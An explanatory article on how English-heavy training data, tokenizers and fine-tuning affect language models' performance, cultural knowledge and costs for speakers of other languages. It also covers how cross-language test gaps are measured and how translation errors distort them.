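# Bias against non-English speakers in language models trained on English, and its part in tuning how models reason

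## What English-only training is, and what bias against non-English speakers can mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn nearly all their abilities from text, most of it in English. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Swahili or Thai, or in English learned at school, may therefore get a worse answer than a native speaker in Ohio would, or one that assumes they live somewhere like Ohio. People call both problems English bias. They also use the term for a more speculative idea, that models pick up a Western way of reasoning from English writing.

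Developers almost never train a language model strictly "only on English", though that is the usual explanation for bias against non-English speakers. In a looser sense, the phrase often fits one part of the training but not another.

### The stages of training

During *pretraining*, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well write more questions instead of an answer, because some texts, such as quiz pages, list questions one after another.

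In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the base model to imitate example answers to example prompts. *Preference tuning* usually follows. A human or AI rater marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the better one. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes the two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a *reward model*, which scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how much raters would like it. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the rated pairs.

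The stages differ enormously in size. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers release all of its data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages complete the base model. The first uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve maths, code and general knowledge, and the second uses another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and a round of reinforcement learning follow. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and the later stages about nine. The developer has far more choice in the later stages, though. As Ryan and colleagues point out, what goes into pretraining depends largely on what is on the web, while the developer decides who rates the answers, which prompts to use and who writes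 the examples.

Each training stage can have its own mix of languages. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across European languages, translated English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish and scored models' answers with a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2. That reward model was trained only on English preference pairs, but it is built on Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was pretrained on many languages.

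Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) used the reverse combination in *Multi-SFT*, fine-tuning base models from OLMo 2, an English-oriented project, on 502,818 examples in English, Italian, French, Spanish and German. Calling either system "English-only" is unclear unless the writer names the training stage.

### How much of the data is English

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English is the most common language in the archive but makes up less than half of it. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) cites figures of 42.08% for English and 6.48% for Russian, the second most common language, in one of the archive's 2025 releases.

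Developers then push the English share up. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists the model's training data as 89.70% English and 8.38% "unknown", which is partly computer code. German is the next largest identified language, at 0.17%. Swahili is not on the list, which covers every language with at least 0.005% of the data. Meta warned that the model would work best in English.

Few developers have been as open since, and the makers of the big commercial chatbots do not disclose what their training data contain. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, therefore estimated the language proportions from what models write. They had each base model write 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, given only the marker that opens a text, and identified the language of each text. They assumed that an unprompted model uses each language in roughly the same proportion as its training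 data. The table gives some of their percentages. The Common Crawl row comes from their own sample of longer documents, and the Llama 2 row from Meta's published figures.

| | English | Russian | German | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 | 89.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
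| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

These estimates are rough. Takase and Honda checked the method against Meta's figures for two sizes of Llama 2 and got good rank correlations, 0.77 and 0.80, but these measure how well the order of the languages matches, not whether a figure such as 73.4% is accurate. The general picture still seems reliable. Russian makes up nearly a tenth of the Common Crawl sample but around 1% or less of every model's estimated training data. Languages other than English and Chinese make up under 4% of the estimate for Qwen 3, which its developers present as multilingual. Models like these, pretrained on several languages but on far more English than any other, are called *English-centric*.

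Fine-tuning data vary more. Ryan and colleagues ran language identification over two public sets. UltraChat is 99.9% English: it has 1,458,969 English examples, 876 Spanish ones, three Indonesian ones and no Bengali at all. Tülu is 86.9% English, with 51 languages in total, and this was an accident. Its makers meant to build an English assistant, but more than four fifths of the foreign examples came in with ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. (The accident helps explain why some models tuned on such data improved in other languages.)

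Some projects now include other languages on purpose. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model of the same name, whose fine-tuning mix has 34.22% of its examples in a multilingual category and adds 46,170 examples in Romansh. Such mixes are still the exception. Baiamonte and colleagues (October 2026) call fine-tuning data "overwhelmingly English-centric". Among the open projects they compare, they count the mixes of Apertus, EuroLLM and Salamandra as multilingual, but not those of OLMo or Nvidia's Nemotron.

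### How a corpus becomes "English", and what slips through

A trillion words is too much text for people to check by hand, so developers run a language identifier over the pages. They very often use fastText, a small, fast classifier that returns a language label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. They keep a page if the label is English and its score is above a cut-off.

FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, keeps only documents that a language classifier scores at 0.65 or higher for English. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes its multilingual successor, reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents passed. The research group LLM360 applied the same rule to the Common Crawl part of its corpus TxT360 and discarded the rest without processing it, as it explained in *about language distribution*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. English text is still plentiful. *SmolLM2*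 (2025), which describes a small model, reports getting 5.1 trillion tokens of English web text by combining two open corpora.

All of these are English by design, but traces of other languages still get into them. One reason is that the filter keeps or rejects whole documents, so an English travel blog that quotes a Swedish menu is kept with the menu in it. Another is that the confidence score does not measure how much of a page is in the language. In *Mangosteen* (2025), researchers building a Thai corpus found that, with a cut-off of 0.5, fastText passed some documents in which only 10 to 40% of the characters were Thai. They took that cut-off from Dolma, the English corpus behind the first OLMo models, and there is no obvious reason to expect the classifier to be much stricter about English.

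Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, used fastText to identify the language of each line in six corpora that people had been treating as English. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, less than 1% of its total. One of the six, C4, had already been filtered for English. They then read 200 of the lines flagged as non-English from each corpus. Most were entirely in another language, some mixed two languages, as when a character in an English story speaks German, and a few were word lists with translations.

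Some of the flagged lines were in English, including 55 of the 200 from a corpus of stories. Across the corpora, these lines tended to be short and were often in non-standard English, such as "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees". A filter that mistakes such lines for a foreign language will remove them, so a filtered corpus can lose some kinds of English and still contain some Swedish.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer think that half a percent of non-English text in the training data matters. They tested older English models on more than 50 languages and found that RoBERTa, for instance, identified parts of speech better in languages with more text in its training data (correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes). A language's similarity to English predicted performance less well. They concluded that "no model is truly monolingual when pretrained at scale". They did not retrain a model on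 entirely English text, which would settle the matter.

Later work on the OLMo models, whose training data anyone can search, partly fits their account. In *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers found enough French, Chinese and Japanese documents in parts of Dolma to select about 450,000 for an experiment. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo-7B recalls a fact in a given language mainly when the fact appears often in the data. But the model also recalled some facts that were rare in the language of the question, mostly by transferring them from English.

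That second route may not need leftover text at all. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) audited the corpora of Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on one language, and found at most 0.1% English in the nine languages of its main analysis. For a model trained on 1,000 megabytes of text, that is at most about one megabyte of English, less than the smallest training set the paper tested. The paper concluded that this English could not have supplied the cross-lingual ability it measured. (The Swahili corpus, from noisier web sources, was 1.54% English.) So leftover text probably explains some of what "English" models can do in other languages, and something that languages have in common explains some of the rest.

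### Who the non-English speakers are

"Non-English speakers" here means both people who use another language with the model and people who write to it in English as a second language. A Tanzanian accountant may belong to the first group at home and the second at work, and the problems are different. The model has seen little Swahili text of the kind the accountant writes, and although it has seen plenty in English, most of that is by people who write differently. Speakers of Indian or Nigerian English are close to the second group, although many have spoken English all their lives.

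### Four claims

People who say that English training makes models biased against such speakers may be making any of four claims.

- A: the model serves speakers of other languages worse.
- B: it answers with Western opinions and values.
- C: it reasons in a Western style.
- D: tuning on English preference data makes B and C stronger.

These are easy to confuse, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another. Suppose a woman in Dodoma asks a chatbot, in Swahili, what she should do about a family request. Her *baba mdogo* (her father's younger brother, literally "little father") wants her to pay his son's school fees, and she would have to use money she has saved for a plot of land.

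The model might mistake *baba mdogo* for a stepfather and give her advice, in clumsy Swahili, about the wrong man. That would be a case of A, even if nothing about the advice were Western. If an English speaker who writes "uncle" gets sensible advice, the difference in quality is a *performance gap*. Researchers usually look for such gaps with a *parallel test*, in which a model gets the same questions in two or more languages. School maths suits this well because the right answer is the same everywhere. In tests by Takase and Honda, a small version of Llama 3.1 solved 78.8% of the problems in English and 54.8% in Swahili.

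Or the reply might tell her, in faultless Swahili, to keep her savings and set boundaries with her relatives. A grader checking comprehension and grammar would give it full marks. But if most Americans would agree with that advice and most Tanzanians would not, the answer shows a *cultural skew*, meaning it is closer to the values of some societies than of others. This is a case of B without A, and switching to English might not help her because she could get the same advice.

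C concerns how the model gets to its answer. Cultural psychologists contrast *analytic* thinking, which focuses on separate objects and rules, with *holistic* thinking, which focuses on context and relations, and they associate analytic thinking with the West. The model might tell her to pay half the fees, as her aunt would, but get there by listing her income, the fees and the price of land and applying a rule about what share of savings a person can afford to give away, barely considering who has helped whom in the family before. The *reasoning style* would then arguably be Western even though the advice is local. Many current models write out a *reasoning trace*, a step-by-step working, before the final answer, and the trace may be in English when the question is in Swahili. The language of the trace doesn't determine the reasoning style, because a model can reason about family ties in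 English or apply a list of rules in Swahili.

D is a claim about change, so testing it requires comparing the model before and after preference tuning. If the model already gave the advice about boundaries before tuning, and gave it no more strongly afterwards, B is true and D is false for this case. D can also be true while B is false, because tuning might move a model towards American answers but leave it closer to Tanzanian ones. Tuning can also affect a model's language ability and its opinions differently. Ryan and colleagues tested the two separately and found that tuning made several models better in languages other than English while moving their opinions towards those of the United States.

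D also has a narrower form, *reasoning-style tuning*, which aims to change how a model reasons. The better and worse answers differ in how they reach a conclusion. One English-only dataset, for example, pairs answers from quick, intuitive thinking with answers from slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2. Most preference data instead reward answers for being helpful or harmless, and any effect on reasoning style is a side effect. If English examples can give a model a Western style of reasoning, the effect should be easiest to see in reasoning-style tuning.

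## How English-only data shuts out speakers of other languages

A model trained mostly on English can serve a Swahili speaker worse than an English speaker for several reasons. The first arises before pretraining, in the program that cuts text into tokens.

### The tokenizer

A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens using a fixed list of pieces, its vocabulary. Developers usually build this list by running an algorithm called byte-pair encoding on a large sample of text. The algorithm starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, adds the joined pair to the list as a new piece, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. GPT-4's list has 100,277 pieces.

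If a tokenizer's training sample is mostly English, it merges *t* and *h* early, then forms *the*, and eventually turns most common English words into single tokens. Pairs of Hindi characters are seldom frequent enough to merge, so few enter the vocabulary. Hindi text also takes more bytes to begin with, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi character. *Hello* takes 5 bytes and नमस्ते (*namaste*) takes 18, so a tokenizer with no Hindi merges would split नमस्ते into 18 tokens.

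OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which announced a model with a new tokenizer, gives token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages. The English and Hindi versions are similar in length, at 82 and 87 characters, but GPT-4's tokenizer split the English into 27 tokens and the Hindi into 90. It split the Telugu version into 159. The new tokenizer, whose vocabulary is twice as large, uses 24 tokens for the English, 31 for the Hindi and 45 for the Telugu. The ratio of Hindi to English tokens fell from 3.3 to 1.3.

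Tests on short everyday sentences overstate how well the new tokenizer performs. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) ran nine tokenizers on 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages. They divided each language's total token count by the total for the same sentences in English, and the table gives some of these ratios. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and Sarvam is an Indian company.

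| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Most languages gained a lot from the newer OpenAI tokenizer, but Santali, which has its own alphabet, got slightly worse. An unfamiliar script can't fully explain the disparity, since Mizo uses Latin letters and still needs 1.8 times as many tokens as English. Arimbur and colleagues point to the scarcity of Mizo text on the web. The Sarvam column suggests that most of the disparity is avoidable. Sarvam's tokenizer stays at or below 2.5 for every Indian language tested and needs only about 1% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's, though its vocabulary is larger.

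*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) reported that GPT-4's tokenizer needed 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. The gap still varies widely by developer. In *M-GATE* (2026), Google's tokenizer never needed more than 3.4 times as many tokens as it did for English, while Mistral's and Nvidia's needed about 13 times as many for Khmer. These ratios can make a tokenizer look better than it is if it is also inefficient at English, as *M-GATE* found with Claude 4.7 and 4.8.

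The extra tokens cost money, because businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token. Arimbur and colleagues priced an imaginary GPT-4o support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each using 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At November 2026 prices, it would cost 56,640 rupees a month in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia. These estimates assume that support chats need extra tokens in the same proportion as the study's translated sentences. A long English instruction at the start of every chat would narrow the gap.

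Extra tokens also make responses slower. A model writes one token at a time, so an answer in Odia, which needs about five times as many tokens as the same answer in English, takes about five times as long. The slowdown can also be greater than the increase in tokens. *The Script Tax* (2026) tested two multilingual models on the same content written in two ways, and the version with about 3.4 times as many tokens was 16.5 times slower to process.

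The extra tokens also fill up a model's *context window*, the limit on how many tokens it can handle at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) estimates how much text fits by dividing the window by the token ratio. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 128,000 tokens of Odia hold about as much text as 25,500 tokens of English, so the start of a conversation or a long document drops out of the window much sooner.

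*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports even larger gaps for some African languages, measured in tokens per word. GPT-5's tokenizer averages 1.22 tokens per word for English and 8.97 for Amharic, or 7.4 times as many. This overstates the penalty, because one Amharic word often expresses what English spreads over several, so the same message takes fewer words in Amharic. Comparing tokenizers on the same language avoids this problem and shows how much developers can reduce the penalty. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, the ratio of Amharic to English falls from 7.4 to 2.5.

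Across 15 African languages, Somide found no correlation (0.04) between how many pieces a language's text is cut into and GPT-4o's published test scores. Wolof, cut into only 1.5 times as many pieces as English, averaged 37.0%, while Amharic averaged 59.3%. Somide explains this by how much text in each language the model was trained on. That seems plausible for Wolof, but Somide did not measure the amount of text, and 15 languages are too few to rule out a modest effect of the tokenizer. Sanmi Koyejo, whose team at Stanford University adapted a model to Vietnamese, says in Stanford HAI's *Improving Equity and Access to Non-English Large Language Models* (2024) that doing tokenization well was crucial to performance.

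### Missing words, facts and customs

A model can learn a language's idioms, and the facts its speakers take for granted, only from text that contains them. Machine-translating English text may not supply either. In Stanford University's 2025 interview *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, Koyejo says that phrases machine-translated into Vietnamese made sense word by word but were highly unnatural. Translation also keeps the content of the original, so a million American web pages translated into Vietnamese would still contain a great deal about Thanksgiving and very little about Tết, the Vietnamese new year.

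To find out what is missing, researchers have to separate failures to understand a question from gaps in knowledge. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from local school, professional and licensing exams. They used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English so that they could test a model in both languages. If a model fails a question in Hausa but answers it correctly in English, the language is probably the obstacle, whereas failing in both probably means it lacks the knowledge.

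They also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge required. Some concern widely documented facts about a place, such as a major historical event, while others concern things recorded mainly in local sources, such as a folk instrument or a regional dish. The four commercial models they tested scored 14.5 points lower on average on the second kind, even in the original language. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of them, scored 86.4% on the first kind and 75.2% on the second.

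Part of that drop comes from how GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, since it counted a question as local if good English sources for the answer seemed to be lacking. Human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time. The local questions may also simply be harder.

A second result from Romanou and colleagues depends less on the labels. They looked for questions that 23 models, taken together, answered no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the questions about a particular place that have a fixed answer. Among countries with many questions, the share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. English is an official language in both, but a Ghanaian who asks one of these questions in fluent English gets no better an answer than one who asks in Ewe.

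Countries that share a language can have different customs and rules. The voting age or speed limit may differ between Bolivia and Spain, so even a model that understands Spanish perfectly has to know which country the user means.

### What carries over from English

Models do carry a good deal from English into other languages, most clearly in school maths. Takase and Honda's estimates, described earlier, put all languages outside the web's ten most common, including Telugu, at a combined 1.0% of Qwen 3's training data. Yet a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) solved 84.0% of a set of maths problems in Telugu, compared with 95.6% in English. It seems unlikely that the model learned arithmetic from so little Telugu.

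Adapting math problems to local life seems to have little effect on the strongest models' overall scores. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) compared translated problems with locally adapted versions, and GPT 5.4 and Gemma 4 did only slightly worse on the adapted ones. But the problems each model got wrong weren't the same in both versions, so the models are still somewhat sensitive to wording or setting.

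According to *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), models handle facts differently from reasoning because reasoning builds on generalisation, while a fact has to be in the training data. A model that can parse a question in Telugu can multiply seven by eight as it would in English, but it can't work out the name of a village festival that is missing from its training data.

A language model may be unable to recall a fact it learned in English when asked in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by further training an English model on Persian text that didn't mention the people and things it would later be asked about. Any correct answers in Persian beyond what guessing would yield must therefore have drawn on what it had learned in English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, and the paper concludes that most of what it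 had learned in English was not accessible in Persian.

How much training on one language helps a model learn another depends on the pair. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and measured or estimated this effect for many pairs. They start with a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language, such as Swahili, and record its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then train a second model on half Swahili and half English and count the tokens it needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, half of them Swahili, the English didn't help and the score is 0. If it needs 63 billion, only 31.5 billion of them are Swahili, and the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the model needed more Swahili with English added than without it.

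In Longpre and colleagues' main comparison, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages, more than any other language. This is good evidence that English data is useful to people who don't speak English. But they also found that a shared script made a large difference, with an average score of −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs without. Both averages are negative, so a partner language picked at random tends to interfere. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Loss is also a poor measure of whether a model knows local facts, because predicting the next word depends mostly on grammar and common vocabulary.

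### Adding a language to an English-centric model

If skills transfer between languages, the cheap way to serve Japanese speakers would be to train a strong English-centric model further on Japanese text, which researchers call continual pretraining. The alternative is to train a new model from scratch on data that includes a lot of Japanese. Takase and Honda compared the two in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*.

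The researchers used their estimates of training data to work out how much Japanese text each model was trained on. They tested the estimation method on Llama 2 and on three models whose training text is public, two from the Japanese project LLM-jp and one from OLMo. For these three, the rank correlations were 0.61 to 0.71, somewhat lower than for Llama 2.

Takase and Honda chose Japanese because many companies have further trained existing models in it, and because it has good tests of local knowledge. They compared four such models, one based on Llama 3.1 and three on Qwen2.5, with their originals and with Sarashina and LLM-jp, two families of models trained from scratch on large amounts of Japanese. They gave all the models maths problems and general exam questions, both translated from English, to measure skills that should not depend on the country. They also used three sets of questions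 about Japan to measure what they call cultural understanding. These are mostly quiz and encyclopedia questions, so they test what a model knows about Japan, not whether it shares Japanese values.

The table shows seven of the models. Compute, as Takase and Honda measure it, is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of Japanese tokens. The last column gives the average score on their three tests about Japan.

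| Model | Parameters (billions) | Japanese tokens (billions, partly estimated) | Compute on Japanese (10²¹) | Maths in Japanese (%) | Questions about Japan (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 274 | 2.2 | 53.2 | 43.3 |
| Swallow (Llama 3.1, further trained) | 8 | 484 | 3.9 | 60.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 144 | 4.6 | 76.0 | 53.7 |
| ELYZA (Qwen2.5, further trained) | 32 | 164 | 5.2 | 69.2 | 61.7 |
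| ABEJA (Qwen2.5, further trained) | 32 | 214 | 6.8 | 32.8 | 68.0 |
| Sarashina2.2 (from scratch) | 3 | 2,339 | 7.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 (from scratch) | 13 | 911 | 11.8 | 66.0 | 67.1 |

Takase and Honda then plotted scores against compute. Scores on the translated tests rose with the logarithm of total compute, regardless of the training language. On the questions about Japan, the further-trained models scored far above other models with the same total compute. But when Takase and Honda counted only the compute used for Japanese, most of that advantage disappeared, and the further-trained models followed roughly the same trend as the ones trained from scratch. They conclude that further training doesn't save compute. If they are right, the trillions of English tokens used to train Llama 3.1 added almost nothing to its knowledge of Japan.

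Because the line is logarithmic, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. For a model of a given size, going from 1,000 to 2,000 billion tokens of Japanese should help about as much as going from 100 to 200 billion, but it takes ten times as much additional compute.

However, compute on Japanese explains only a little over half of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.57). ABEJA and Sarashina match the theory almost perfectly, with nearly equal compute and nearly equal scores, although only Sarashina was trained from scratch. But Swallow beat both models trained from scratch on the questions about Japan, with a third of LLM-jp's compute and little more than half of Sarashina's, which looks very much like a cost advantage. Because these models come from different companies with different data, one exception doesn't refute the general pattern, but seven or so noisy comparisons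 can't support a conclusion as strong as "no cost advantage". The study also covers only one language and no model above 32 billion parameters.

Longpre and colleagues reached a more favourable result for further training, at least on small compute budgets. They trained models on one language at a time, either from scratch or from a checkpoint (a saved model) that had already seen many languages. The models trained from the checkpoint did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The study measured loss, which mostly reflects command of the language, so the two studies can both be right. Starting from an existing model may help with Japanese but not much with knowledge of Japan. An English-only checkpoint might also help less than the multilingual one they used.

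For most languages, developers have so little text that they will almost certainly do better to start from an existing model than to train one from scratch. In the web corpus that Longpre and colleagues used, even Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as much text as English.

Developers who adapt an existing model to another language should expect its maths ability to carry over with little extra work, but local knowledge to take more. Further training can also do damage. ABEJA's score in Japanese maths fell from 76.0% to 32.8%, although the model still had the ability, since it scored 83.2% on the same problems when the examples in the prompt showed it working in English. The new model also usually keeps the old tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues got exactly the same token counts from Sarvam-M, which Sarvam built on a Mistral model, as from Mistral's own tokenizer. Odia takes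 12.9 times as many tokens as English on that tokenizer, compared with 1.4 times on the one Sarvam used for its later models.

### Who is left out

In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler compared how many speakers languages have with how much text they have. Languages of rich countries are well represented online, while those of low- and middle-income countries are under-represented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

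According to the Stanford University interview, chatbots work well for the 1.52 billion people who speak English, less well for the 97 million who speak Vietnamese, and worse still for the 1.5 million who speak Nahuatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico. Vietnamese has enough readers and writers to sustain a large amount of online text, and Koyejo's team could adapt an existing model with a fairly modest amount of good text. For Nahuatl, developers may first have to collect text from people who have reason to be wary, because outsiders have often taken data from small communities and given nothing back.

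Koyejo calls languages *low-resource* when they have little computer-readable data, however many speakers they have. His example is Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but much poorer digital records than Welsh, a language with far fewer speakers. Model performance varies widely among low-resource languages. In the scores that Somide used, GPT-4o averaged 74.4% in Swahili, twice its score in Wolof.

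The largest estimate comes from the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment whose partners include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the World Bank Group. It estimates that 3.4 billion people speak languages that are under-represented in today's models, and aims to let all of them use AI in their own language within five years. Models can still be usable in an under-represented language, so the figure doesn't mean that 3.4 billion people get nothing from them.

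Speakers of other languages sometimes face barriers besides language. In 2024 Sang Truong, who worked on the Vietnamese model with Koyejo, told Stanford HAI that people in Vietnam needed an American phone number to register for some leading models, and that the $20 fee would buy a week or two of food there.

### "English is more plentiful, and skills transfer"

Developers can reply that they use English because there is more of it, and that everyone benefits from the skills a model learns that way. This is largely right for the best models on subjects that are the same everywhere. On questions in Romanou and colleagues' collection that don't depend on place, such as physics and formal logic, three of the four commercial models scored slightly higher in the original languages than in English translation, though poor translations may account for some of the difference. Adding languages also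 takes more compute. Longpre and colleagues estimate that supporting four times as many languages, without getting worse at any of them, takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text, or about 3.8 times the compute.

The argument is weaker for the smaller models that people can download and run themselves. On the same questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 53.8% in English and 37.5% in the original languages. Larger models of this kind score higher overall, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable sign that the gap narrows with size. The supply of text doesn't explain everything either, because developers choose to make English a much larger share of the training data than it is of the web.

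The argument fails on local knowledge and on tokens. More English text can't teach a model what English speakers never wrote down, and it doesn't reduce the number of tokens a sentence in Odia takes. *MSQA* (2026), a test built from questions written in each language, found that generic web search did not consistently close gaps in cultural knowledge. The paper recommends connecting models to authoritative sources in the local language and training them on more text from the region.

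Takase and Honda argue that if developers judge a multilingual model by translated maths problems, they can keep raising its scores by spending more on English, and they have little reason to notice what it doesn't know about Japan.

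## How performance and fairness are compared across languages

Researchers usually build a parallel test by translating a set of English questions. The gap between a model's scores in English and in another language can overstate the problem, because some of the translations are wrong, or understate it, because many of the questions are about America. Researchers also run opinion surveys in parallel, but those have no right answers and are covered in a later section.

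### Four ways to score a parallel test

The *absolute gap* is the English score minus the score in the other language. The small Llama 3.1 model mentioned earlier solved 78.8% of its maths problems in English and 54.8% in Swahili, a gap of 24 points. The *ratio to English* is the other language's score divided by the English score, here 0.70. A weaker model that solved 48% in English and 24% in Swahili would have the same gap but a ratio of only 0.50. For strong models, both measures can hide large differences in error rates. A model that scores 98% in English and 90% in French has a gap of 8 points and a ratio of 0.92, but it gives five times as many wrong answers in French.

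With dozens of languages, an average can hide very poor results in a few, so some researchers also report the score in the worst language, or the gap between the best and worst. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) does this for 11 models and 31 languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had almost the same average, 34.4% and 34.0%, but the gap was 35 points for Gemini and 49 for GPT-4o. A small gap can also mean that a model does poorly in every language. The smallest, 8 points, belonged to a version of Qwen2.5 that averaged 2.5%.

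*Consistency* measures whether a model gets the same questions right in two languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of questions a model answers correctly in both languages, divided by the number it answers correctly in at least one. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in English and 70 in Swahili. If all 70 are among the 80, consistency is 70/80, or 0.88. If only 55 are, the model got 95 questions right in at least one language, and consistency is 55/95, or 0.58. The accuracy gap is 10 points in both cases, but in the second the model answers 15 questions correctly only in Swahili.

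Zhao and colleagues found higher consistency between Indo-European languages, such as English and German, than between an Indo-European language and one from another family. Models also vary between repeated runs in a single language, so a consistency below 1 doesn't by itself show that language caused the difference.

### How much of a gap can come from translation

GPT-5 seemed much better at school maths in Swahili than in French on MGSM, a widely used test of 250 English problems that professional translators put into ten other languages. It solved 97.6% of the problems in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. If the amount of training text explained performance, GPT-5 should have done better in French than in Swahili. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) traced most of the gap to faults in the test.

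The program that read the models' answers caused part of the problem. It treated a dot as a decimal point and dropped any zeros after it, so it read two thousand written in a French style, 2.000, as 2. A more flexible program raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%. It also recognised Bengali numerals. Google's Gemma 3 had lost about half its marks in Bengali because the first program did not.

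The rest of the gap came from translation errors in the questions. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version applied the discount to every glass after the first. Four glasses cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that read the German correctly was marked wrong. Another German question had lost the word "not". After the questions were also corrected, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English, reducing the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The table shows scores before and after both corrections.

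| Model | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 100.0 | 95.6 → 99.2 | 93.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 98.4 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 |
| GPT OSS (20B) | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 75.6 → 81.2 |

The corrected test may be slightly too easy. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models failed, and kept retranslating or rewording them until models could solve them. Some of those questions may have been hard because of the language rather than a mistake. Still, the German errors are clearly errors, and selection can't account for all 18 points of GPT-5's improvement in French, since ten of them came from reading the numbers correctly.

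Even a small share of mistranslated questions can create an apparent gap between languages or exaggerate a real one. Suppose a model solves 90% of sound questions in both English and Swahili. The test has 1,000 questions, and in 80 of them the translator has changed the meaning, so that a correct reading leads to an answer that is marked wrong. The model gets 900 right in English. In Swahili it gets 90% of the other 920, which is 828, and appears to be 7.2 percentage points worse, although the true gap is zero. If it solved only 85% of sound Swahili questions, it would get 782 right, and the apparent gap would be 11.8 points, more than twice the true gap of 5.

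The false part of the gap is the share of faulty questions multiplied by how many points the faults take off the score on those questions (here, 8% times 90 points). Most real faults lower the score less than this. For example, one German problem in MGSM had Thursday where the English had Tuesday, and most models still gave the intended answer.

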